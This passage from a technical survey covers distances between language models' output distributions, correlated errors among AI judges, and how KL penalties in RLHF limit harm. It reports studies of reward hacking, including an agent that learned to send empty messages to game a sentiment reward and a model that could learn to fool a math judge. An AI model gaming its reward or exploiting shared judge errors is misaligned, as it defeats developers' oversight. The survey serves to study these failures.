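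An identifiability theorem states that this is the only kind of difference possible. If two models give exactly the same next-token distribution for every text, a single invertible matrix A turns the second model's hidden states f′(x) into the first model's:

f(x) = A f′(x)

Such a map can stretch, rotate or skew the space of hidden states but cannot bend it. The theorem requires a "diversity" condition, that both the hidden states and the differences between unembeddings span all m dimensions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) points out that language models can easily meet this condition because they have far more tokens than dimensions. The two models may have different architectures, but they need the same vocabulary and the same m. The theorem covers only the final hidden state.

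The proof compares one baseline token with m others. The logarithm of each token's probability relative to the baseline is a linear function of the hidden state, so the m log-ratios give m linear equations, which are enough to solve for the hidden state. Two models with equal probabilities have equal log-ratios, so their hidden states can differ only by a linear map.

### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

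Two separately trained models will almost never have exactly equal outputs, so in practice we need to know whether nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent hidden states. The proof suggests they may not, because the hidden state depends on log-ratios, and the log-ratios of rare tokens can change a lot while KL divergence barely changes, as the second section showed.

Suppose two image classifiers are almost certain that a picture shows a truck but disagree about the next most likely label.

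| | Truck | Automobile | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9999 | 0.000099 | 0.000001 |
| Second model | 0.9999 | 0.000001 | 0.000099 |

The KL divergence is 0.00045 nats, but the logit distance (defined in the second section) is 6.5. If the two rare labels become a hundred times rarer in both models, the KL divergence falls to 0.0000045 nats, but the logit distance stays at 6.5.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have hidden states that no linear map comes close to matching. In their construction, the labels' unembeddings have equal length but different directions, and each input's hidden state is closest in direction to the correct label's unembedding. The second model uses the same directions but assigns them to different labels, so labels that were neighbors in the first model may be far apart in the second. Both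 models predict the same label for every input and differ only in the probabilities they give the unlikely labels. Lengthening the unembeddings concentrates more probability on the predicted label in both models, which reduces the KL divergence without changing the hidden states.

They simulated such a pair and measured the similarity of the two sets of hidden states by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map turns one set into the other and 0 if the sets have no linear relation.

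| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

KL fell by a factor of almost 9,000, and the hidden states remained unrelated.

Ordinary training can produce a similar rearrangement. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using hidden states of only two numbers. In one run, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another they lay between automobiles and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. The KL between them was large, about 1.1 nats, so the experiment shows that equally good models can differ internally, but not that models with a small KL do so in practice.

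Larger networks may differ less from one another. Wider networks learned more similar hidden states on an artificial task, and Nielsen and colleagues cite earlier studies with the same trend. The theorem shows what is possible when the KL divergence is small, but training may still lead large models to similar solutions.

### What a small logit distance guarantees

In their 2026 paper on logit distance, Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small logit distance does guarantee similar hidden states:

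mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

Here d is the logit distance, m is the number of directions in which the logits can vary, and μ is the variance of the logits in the direction where they vary least. If m is 1,000, μ is 1 and d is 10, the correlation is at least 0.9. The same bound applies to the unembeddings. It weakens if the model hardly uses one of its dimensions, because μ is then close to zero.

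KL can provide a similar guarantee only if both models give every token a probability of at least some floor τ. The squared logit distance is then at most a fixed multiple of KL (see the second section). The multiplier given there for a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, 87 million, is unrealistically low because it assumes that every token is equally likely.

Suppose instead that the floor τ is one in a billion. The multiplier becomes 1.7 trillion, so a KL of 0.015 nats, which is typical of a good 4-bit copy, guarantees only that the logit distance is below about 160,000. But the floor alone keeps the logit distance below about 8,100, because the two models' log-probabilities for any token can differ by at most 20.7. The KL bound is tighter than this only when KL is below τ/4 times the vocabulary size, or 0.000038 nats, which is about 400 times smaller than the KL of that copy. Nielsen and colleagues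 show that no proof can improve the dependence on τ by more than logarithmic factors, even with Jensen-Shannon divergence in place of KL.

### What students learn from a teacher's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The usual training loss is KL divergence, so a student could match its teacher's predictions closely without acquiring the teacher's internal structure.

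Nielsen and colleagues tested this on SUB, a set of synthetic bird pictures that each have one of 33 species labels and one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest color. They trained the teachers to represent both the species and the attribute, then trained students to match the teachers' outputs for the species. One group of students minimized KL, another minimized the squared differences between logits, and a third minimized the absolute differences. They then tested how accurately a linear classifier could predict the attribute from each model's hidden state.

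| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The KL student classified species slightly more accurately than its teacher, but the attribute could be recovered from its hidden state barely more often than by guessing (3%). The logit students preserved most of the attribute information because it also affects the logits of unlikely species. Those logits contain enough information to reconstruct the hidden state, since there are 33 species and the hidden state has only 10 numbers. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with a correlation of 0.52 for KL students and about 0.77 for logit students.

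These results are strong evidence that accuracy doesn't show whether a student has kept its teacher's internal structure. The evidence against KL is less clear because, on SUB, the logit students also ended up with a lower KL from the teacher than the students trained to minimize KL. Part of the gap may therefore be due to how well each kind of training worked. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the experiment on language models, where many of the logits for unlikely tokens may be noise that a student is better off not copying. A developer may also want a student to lack some of its teacher's knowledge, as in unlearning by distillation.

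### Mapping a thousand models

Comparing hidden states requires access to a model's internals, and comparing next-token distributions requires a shared vocabulary. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) avoids both requirements by comparing the probabilities that models give to whole texts. It scored 10,000 passages of about 970 bytes with 1,018 open models. Each model's coordinates are its log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the passages. For two models p and q,

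KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ × the variance of (log p(x) − log q(x)) over the passages x

This is the small-change formula from the section on Fisher information, applied to whole texts instead of single tokens. Suppose the first model's log-likelihood minus the second's is 3, 1, −1 and −3 nats on four passages. The variance is 5, so the estimated KL is half that, 2.5 nats per passage. Adding the same amount to all four differences would not change the estimate, which is useful because a model that saw the passages during training tends to give all of them unusually high probabilities.

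The method also takes little compute. Although 1,018 models form more than 500,000 pairs, each model scores the passages only once, which takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters. The distances often reflect a model's origins. The closest model to Llama-3-8B was a re-uploaded copy of it, at a distance of 0.000 bits per byte of text. The closest model to one DeepSeek base model was a larger DeepSeek base model with a different architecture, at 0.19 bits per byte. The smaller model's own chat version was farther away, at 0.36.

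The formula assumes that both models are close to the distribution that produced the passages, which is doubtful for very different models. The estimated KL between CodeGemma-2B, a programming model, and its nearest neighbor was 1,655 nats per passage, far too large for a small-change approximation. Very unlikely passages can also dominate the variance, so the study raised the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods to a fixed minimum. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, a token-level form of the estimate correlated at 0.89 with the exact KL across passages. The exact KL for whole passages was too hard to compute, so the study compared the distances with another approximation and found a correlation of 0.90.

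In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) extended the method to how models respond to prompts. They used 552 models to score fixed responses to a set of prompts. To check the resulting distances, they also estimated KL from responses that a few models generated. The two estimates ranked pairs of models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for 8 models and 0.83 for 24. This supports using the map to find which models are closest, but it does not show that the KL values are accurate.

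The same map can show one model under different prompts. Oyama and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each prompt, repeated the prompt, or did both. The shift from doing both was close to the sum of the two separate shifts, with a typical error of about 6%.

### A case where the choice of distance hardly mattered

*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* compared 32 models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, using only their written responses to 10,000 prompts. One distance uses a single embedding per response and averages the distances between two models' embeddings across prompts. A second uses one embedding per token and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the sets of token embeddings for two responses to the same prompt. Across the 496 pairs of models, the two distances had a rank correlation of 0.98, and they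 gave the same nearest neighbor for 28 of the 32 models.

Much of the agreement probably comes from similarities between the distances. Both use the same responses, match them by prompt and average over thousands of prompts. The embedding of a whole response is the average of its token embeddings. MMD with a wide kernel mostly measures the difference between such averages, so the two formulas can be nearly equivalent.

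The models also varied greatly. GPT-2, from 2019, had an average distance of 88.5 from the others, while the closest pair was 6.8 apart. GPT-2 or one unusual Qwen model appears in 61 of the 496 pairs, and almost any reasonable distance would rank those pairs among the farthest apart. Ranking near-identical copies would be a harder test.

Changing more than the formula had a larger effect. Distances computed with three other embedding models had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original distances. The correlation fell to 0.77 with the Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy, which compares how each model's responses are spread out relative to each other, without matching responses by prompt. By this measure, 14 models had a nearest neighbor from their own family, compared with 21 by the original distance.

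Under every version, models from different families became more alike over time. None of the distances shows whether the shared answers were correct.

### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Equal accuracy does not show whether two models fail on the same questions. Raw agreement is also misleading, because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. If their mistakes are independent, two models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of the questions, while two models with 50% accuracy are both right on 25%.

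Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach:

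chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. CAPA is 0 for independent models and at most 1.

The table applies CAPA to two models that each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly and are certain of their answers. It also includes error consistency, an older measure that compares only which questions the models get wrong.

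| How the mistakes overlap | Same answer | Error consistency | CAPA | First model's mistakes that the second repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong answers | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Same questions, different wrong answers | 90% | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0% |
| Independent | 81% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3% |
| Different questions | 80% | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0% |

The last column matters most when the second model checks the first by answering the same questions. In the top row, the second model never flags a mistake, even though it is as accurate as in the other rows. The second row shows why Goel and colleagues wanted to replace error consistency, which counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

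CAPA is not a behavioral distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones. Compared with itself, the model has a KL of 0, which means it is identical, but it also has a CAPA of 0, which means it is no more similar than an independent model. CAPA is still informative here, because the errors in two separately sampled answers from this model would be independent.

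#### How similar current models' mistakes are

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 other models' written answers to difficult questions. The judges did not have access to the correct answers. They gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). In a separate analysis of 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

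A larger comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) supports this trend. It covered questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

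Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, since test writers choose some wrong options because they are tempting. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will also agree on a correct answer that is marked as a mistake. These effects could explain part of the similarity, and perhaps part of its increase with accuracy.

#### Whether a more different checker helps

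The obvious remedy is to choose a checker from another model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They measured "false agreement", the share of false claims that both models accept. If the models separately accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

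false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would share errors on 0.5% of false claims, and the maximum is 5%.

Suppose two related models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They then both accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate unrelated model, whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 with those of the remaining model, reduces this false agreement to 8.2%. If the unrelated model accepts 23% of false claims instead of 20%, false agreement falls only to 9.0%, about half the reduction.

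Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did very little to reduce false agreement. They read each model's verdict from its activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier, and tried two ways of fitting the probes. With the first, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit was small partly because some families contained only a single, less accurate model. When the researchers left those families out, the benefit was still at most about one percentage point.

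Using probes to read verdicts from activations instead of text reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, after the researchers adjusted the text verdicts to accept claims as often as the probes did. False agreement fell because the probes were more accurate, though their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text verdicts.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that two models share some errors. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum for false agreement, but it misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. A model that rarely contradicts itself can therefore still share many errors with its checker.

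Adding more judges also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges. By a standard formula, those ten are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges, which matches their estimate. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one appeared significantly better only when the analysis ignored the shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share.

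Models can also share errors because the standard used to judge them is flawed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of automated judge when both graded work against written criteria. The cause could be shared training, conventions that human graders followed but the criteria left out, or disagreement among the graders. The study's data could not separate these causes. If the unstated conventions are the main cause, writing them down would help more than finding a judge that differs more from the others.

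## Whether staying close to a trusted model limits harm

Suppose a model, P, almost never gives harmful responses, and a developer modifies it to make a new model, Q. The developer might argue that Q is safe because it is close to P. This argument works with some distances, but with others, Q can be close to P even if a behavior that is extremely rare in P is common in Q.

### What each distance guarantees

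Let p be the probability that P gives a harmful response to a certain prompt, and q the probability that Q does. Each distance puts a different limit on q:

- total variation (TV): q ≤ p + TV
- maximum divergence from Q to P, written D: q ≤ p × e^D
- KL divergence: q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(Q‖P)

TV limits how much probability Q can add to the harmful responses, and maximum divergence limits how many times more likely they can become. The KL limit follows from the data-processing inequality, by which sorting outputs into groups cannot increase KL. When the only groups are "harmful" and "harmless", the KL between the two models' grouped outputs is the left side of the formula.

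The KL limit can be very weak. Suppose p is one in a million and the KL over the whole response is 10 nats. For q = 0.76, the two terms of the formula are 10.29 and −0.34, which add up to 9.95. A KL of 10 nats therefore allows the probability of harm to rise from one in a million to about 76%. A model can reach this limit by giving harmful responses 76% of the time and choosing among the harmful responses, and among the harmless ones, in the same proportions as P.

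The table shows the highest possible q when p is one in a million. All distances except TV are in nats.

| Distance over the whole response | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 1.0% | 10% | 100% | – |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| KL(P‖Q) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| Maximum divergence from Q to P | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 2.2% |

KL(P‖Q), the order that compression researchers usually report, gives a weaker limit on harm than KL(Q‖P) because it weights each response by its probability under P, and P almost never gives the harmful responses.

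Even a KL divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens. The limit on harm also depends on p, the probability that the trusted model P gives a harmful response, which testers can only estimate. If P gives no harmful responses in 10,000 tests, they can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.03%. If p is 0.03%, a KL divergence of 8.1 nats is enough to let q, the other model's probability of a harmful response, reach 100%.

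### A rare difference that averages hide

The limits above apply to a single prompt, but most reported distances are averages over many prompts. Suppose Q is identical to P except on one prompt in a million, where Q always gives a response that P gives with a probability of one in a billion.

| Distance from Q to P | On the rare prompt | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| TV | almost 1 | 0.000001 |
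| KL(Q‖P) | 20.7 nats | 0.00002 nats |

The maximum divergence over all prompts is 20.7 nats, but a test can detect this difference only if it includes the rare prompt. A test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Otherwise, every distance in the test is exactly zero, including the maximum. Testers would need about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of finding the difference.

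Whether a rare harmful response matters depends on the harm and on who chooses the prompts. If the response occurs about once per million ordinary prompts, a service that answers ten million a day would give it about ten times a day. Someone who knew the prompt that triggers it could get it every time, so its average frequency would be irrelevant. More testing does not always help, because in cryptographic theory outputs can differ in ways that no efficient test can detect, as Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) explain in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*.

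### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

The most common use of closeness as a safeguard is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human judgments of a model's responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model to get high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. It maximizes

average reward − β × KL(Q‖P)

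where P is the starting model, Q is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model is always imperfect, so a language model can learn to get high rewards for responses that people would not want. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the penalty is meant to limit it.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the theoretical case for the penalty. The best possible Q has a simple form:

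Q(y) ∝ P(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y. This resembles Bayes' rule, with P as the prior belief about what a good response looks like and the reward as new evidence. Without the penalty, the best Q would give only the responses with the highest reward, however strange they were.

The formula also shows that the penalty sets no fixed limit on harm. Suppose P gives a harmful response with a probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it higher than all the others, which have equal rewards. An error of 5β raises the response's probability to 0.015%, an error of 10β to 2.2%, and an error of 14β to 55%. The penalty therefore protects against reward errors that are small compared with β, but large enough errors can still make the harmful response likely.

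The penalty also preserves some of P's bad behavior. If a bad response scores 5β less than the others, it becomes about 150 times less likely, but its probability never reaches zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that once training is near its optimum, making bad outputs rarer must reduce the average return, which includes the penalty.

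#### High rewards at almost no distance

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of a response's true usefulness and an error. They proved that a small KL divergence can allow an unlimited increase in reward if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very high reward falls more slowly than any exponential function.

To see why, suppose that with probability 10/t, Q gives a response whose reward exceeds a threshold t, and otherwise behaves like P. This raises the average reward by at least 10 for any large t. The table gives the KL from Q to P for a heavy-tailed reward, which exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under P, and for a light-tailed reward, which exceeds t with probability e^(−t) under P.

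| Threshold t | Share of Q's responses above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

Q can get the extra reward while becoming almost identical to P with the heavy tail, but with the light tail it must diverge from P by at least 7.6 nats to raise the average reward by 10.

"Catastrophic" here means that the reward rises without any gain in usefulness, not that Q often does harm. In the second row, only one response in 10,000 differs from what P might have written, so TV limits the added probability of harm to one in 10,000. Such a model would be dangerous only if those few responses could do enormous damage, a possibility that Kwa and colleagues exclude by assuming that usefulness is light-tailed.

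They also proved that weakening the penalty can make the model as useful as one likes if error and usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit. But independence is a strong assumption. If the reward model made errors only on responses of roughly average quality, the errors might average zero, but the very highest rewards would mostly go to average responses with large errors, so selecting for reward would not improve quality.

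Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The rewards looked light-tailed, with some ambiguity when the larger model scored random tokens. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Because an ordinary chat model would almost never write the best one, using it 1% of the time would put a model 13.35 nats away from the ordinary one while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. The two reward models therefore did not show the failure that the theorem proves possible, though the search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts. A developer can rule out the failure by capping the reward, but the capped reward may be less accurate when real gains or losses can be very large.

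#### When the trusted model is an imitation

The starting model in RLHF is trained to imitate human writing and is usually not itself what people trust. It may assign some probability to things that the people it imitates would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable system could exploit this.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but their imitator takes it with probability 0.001. The KL from the people to the imitator is only about 0.001 nats. If Q copies the imitator exactly, the KL from Q to the imitator is zero, but the KL from Q to the people is infinite. Training an imitator reduces the KL from the people to the imitator, but that doesn't limit the KL from Q to the people.

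The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its training data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some of these explanations predict that people will behave normally until some new event occurs and then follow a completely different policy. The training data cannot rule this out, because the event has never happened. If such an explanation takes 20 more bits to write down than the ordinary one, it has about a millionth of the weight. Q can then switch to the new policy after the event while adding at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, to its distance from the imitator, however long it follows that policy.

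More training data helps very little in this theory, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases more slowly over time than any computable function that grows without limit.

The theorem assumes an imitator that no computer could run and a system capable enough to find these policies. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on a real model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a 256-token conversation with a student played by the original Mixtral, and rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead of a penalty.

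With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each time. The first few empty messages used most of the agent's budget. After those, the original Mixtral also predicted more empty messages, so sending them used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent also tended toward empty messages, but less reliably. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral as teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

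An event that uses 10 nats of the KL budget has a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so Mixtral probably overestimates how often people would do this. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty messages were at least as frequent, even though the KL per token was lower. This supports their advice to limit the total KL instead of the KL per token. The experiment is small, with three usable agents at each budget and one simple reward, and it produced a teacher that was unhelpful but not dangerous.

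They nevertheless prefer KL to TV for this purpose. Under a TV limit of 0.01, the best way to increase reward is to move 1% of the probability to the response with the highest reward, even if P would never give it. A finite KL(Q‖P) rules out anything that P never does. Which limit is safer depends on the harm. A 1% chance may be acceptable for a rude reply but not for a catastrophe, while a large KL limit can let a response that is rare under P become very common under Q.

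Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of human behavior assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves. No one yet knows how to build such an imitator efficiently.

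#### Small changes that lead to different situations

A system that acts over many steps can end up in unfamiliar situations even if each action is close to what P would do. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a program that controls a diabetes patient's insulin. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so it learns to give slightly less than the usual dose each time, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

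They therefore compare the states that the two systems visit, together with the actions they take there. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(Q‖P) = average of Q(x)/P(x) − 1, for x drawn from Q

Chi-squared grows in proportion to the probability ratio, while KL grows with its logarithm. With a chi-squared limit of 1, a one-in-a-million event can rise to only about 0.1%. With a KL limit of 1 nat, it can rise to 9.5%, which would require a chi-squared of about 9,000.

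This gives a guarantee that applies even when the reward is wrong. Suppose the imperfect reward has a correlation of c with the true one in the situations that P encounters. Then

true gain ≥ (reward gain − √((1 − c²) χ²)) / c

where each gain is relative to P and in standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.8, the measured reward rises by one standard deviation and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen.

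Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments where training on a flawed reward leads to reward hacking. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Starting system | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
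| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The KL penalty prevented the worst results in every experiment, which is good evidence for using some penalty. A chi-squared penalty on states and actions did much better for insulin, where the KL penalty did not improve on the starting system. For the language model, the two penalties performed almost equally well, and the difference was smaller than the variation between the KL runs. A chatbot that gives one response per prompt has no separate sequence of states to compare, so only the change from KL to chi-squared could matter. The case for comparing states is stronger for agents that use tools over many steps.

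The researchers chose the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which a developer would not have. They found that the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, so its strength may be easier to set without knowing the true reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty when training models on a fixed set of human preferences.

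#### Mixed results since 2025

Recent results differ on how much the KL penalty helps, partly because the experiments use different rewards. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that with an ordinary reward model, the penalty made the trained model much better. With a reward model trained to give cautious scores, the penalty was unnecessary and excluded some good models that were far from the starting point.

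In contrast, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the penalty did not prevent reward hacking. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the scores of a Qwen judge that did not reason before scoring. They tried no penalty and four values of β from 0.001 to 0.1, and a stronger judge found similar reward hacking every time. These penalties might be too weak, because under the formula for the best Q, overrating a response by one point at a β of 0.1 can make it 22,000 times as likely relative to the others.

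*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a method meant to keep the model where the reward is accurate, even if that is far from the starting point. The method favors solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the training objective, because the reward model tends to be more accurate there. It worked better than a KL penalty in several experiments, including one where the model could otherwise have learned to fool a judge grading its math.

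Training a model on a narrow set of bad responses sometimes makes it misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), a KL penalty suppresses this, but a little further training without the penalty can bring it back. The penalty also made it harder for models to learn harmless tasks that differed a lot from what they already did.

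#### Trust regions based on total variation

A trust region limits how far one training update can move a model. The theory behind it uses TV. If every reward lies between −R and R and a response has T tokens, Qi and colleagues prove that

true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 2R × T(T − 1) × TV²

where TV is the largest distance between the old and new next-token distributions after any text. For 500 tokens and a TV of 0.01, the last term is about 50R, so the formula guarantees nothing. A trust region may still work well in practice, but the theorem does not explain why at these lengths.

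A few large updates can destabilize training, as one of their experiments shows. They trained a small model on math problems it could already sometimes solve, and without a trust region, training eventually collapsed. Training stayed stable when they blocked only the updates that lowered the probability of a token in an unsuccessful response by at least 0.5, which made up at most 0.5% of updates. With a threshold of 0.8, training still collapsed. An average distance over all updates could easily have hidden these few large ones.

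Later work has changed how the limit operates. For example, *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) replaces the strict cutoff with a smooth penalty. But a trust region of this kind limits the model's distance from the recent version that generated the training responses, not from a trusted original, so many small updates can still add up to a large change from the original.

### Guarantees relative to safe models

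A developer can also build a limit on distance into how a model chooses its responses. The strongest guarantees use maximum divergence. For example, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts with a system that already meets a limit on risk and restricts the ratio between the new system's probabilities and the original's.

#### Near access-freeness

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) apply this idea to copying. For each copyrighted work, they imagine a "safe" model that never had access to it. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work, its divergence from that work's safe model is at most k bits.

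If the maximum divergence between a model and the safe model is at most k bits, the model is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to reproduce a given work. For example, if k is 10 and the safe model would write a certain passage by chance with probability 2^(−100), the actual model would write it with probability at most 2^(−90). A limit on KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only under an extra assumption, that the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities is nearly always close to its average. If there is a probability δ that the log-ratio is not close to its average, the limit on the probability of copying rises by δ. A δ of 1% would therefore allow the model to copy the passage up to about 1% of the time.

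Vyas and colleagues build such a model by splitting the training data so that each work is in only one half, then training a model on each half. For every possible response, they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose each model recites a different memorized text half the time, and both write the same ordinary text the rest of the time. Each memorized text has zero probability under the model that didn't memorize it, so the combined model writes only the ordinary text.

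Rescaling multiplies the lower of the two models' probabilities by 1/(1 − TV), where TV is the distance between the models' responses. If TV is 0.5, this factor is 2, or one bit. If TV is 0.999999, it is a million. TV between long responses is often close to 1, so the guarantee can be weak for the long passages that matter most in copyright. The KL version uses the square root of the product of the two probabilities instead of the lower probability.

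*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) shows that a model can satisfy this definition and still reveal its training data. Suppose a model answers each request with the next bit of a book, while the safe model answers with a coin flip. The correct bit is twice as likely as under the safe model, so k is 1. But a user can recover a million-bit book with a million requests, because the definition limits each response and not the total.

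Cohen also found a failure that takes only one prompt. In his construction, a model trained on a work outputs it whenever a prompt describes the work's ideas. The model trained on the other half of the data gives the work a tiny probability, but the first model gives every other response zero probability, so after rescaling, the combined model outputs the work every time. The theorem still holds, but k is enormous for that prompt. The construction is artificial, and Cohen accepts that the method may give useful protection in many natural cases.

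Another objection is that dividing the data works only if developers can find every copy and adaptation of each work, which is unrealistic for the huge datasets behind large models. Legal scholars have also objected that a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that a similar text might have come from elsewhere. Cohen's alternative definition covers everything a user does with a model, including repeated requests. It protects users who would probably not have copied the work if the model had never had access to it.

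#### Consensus sampling

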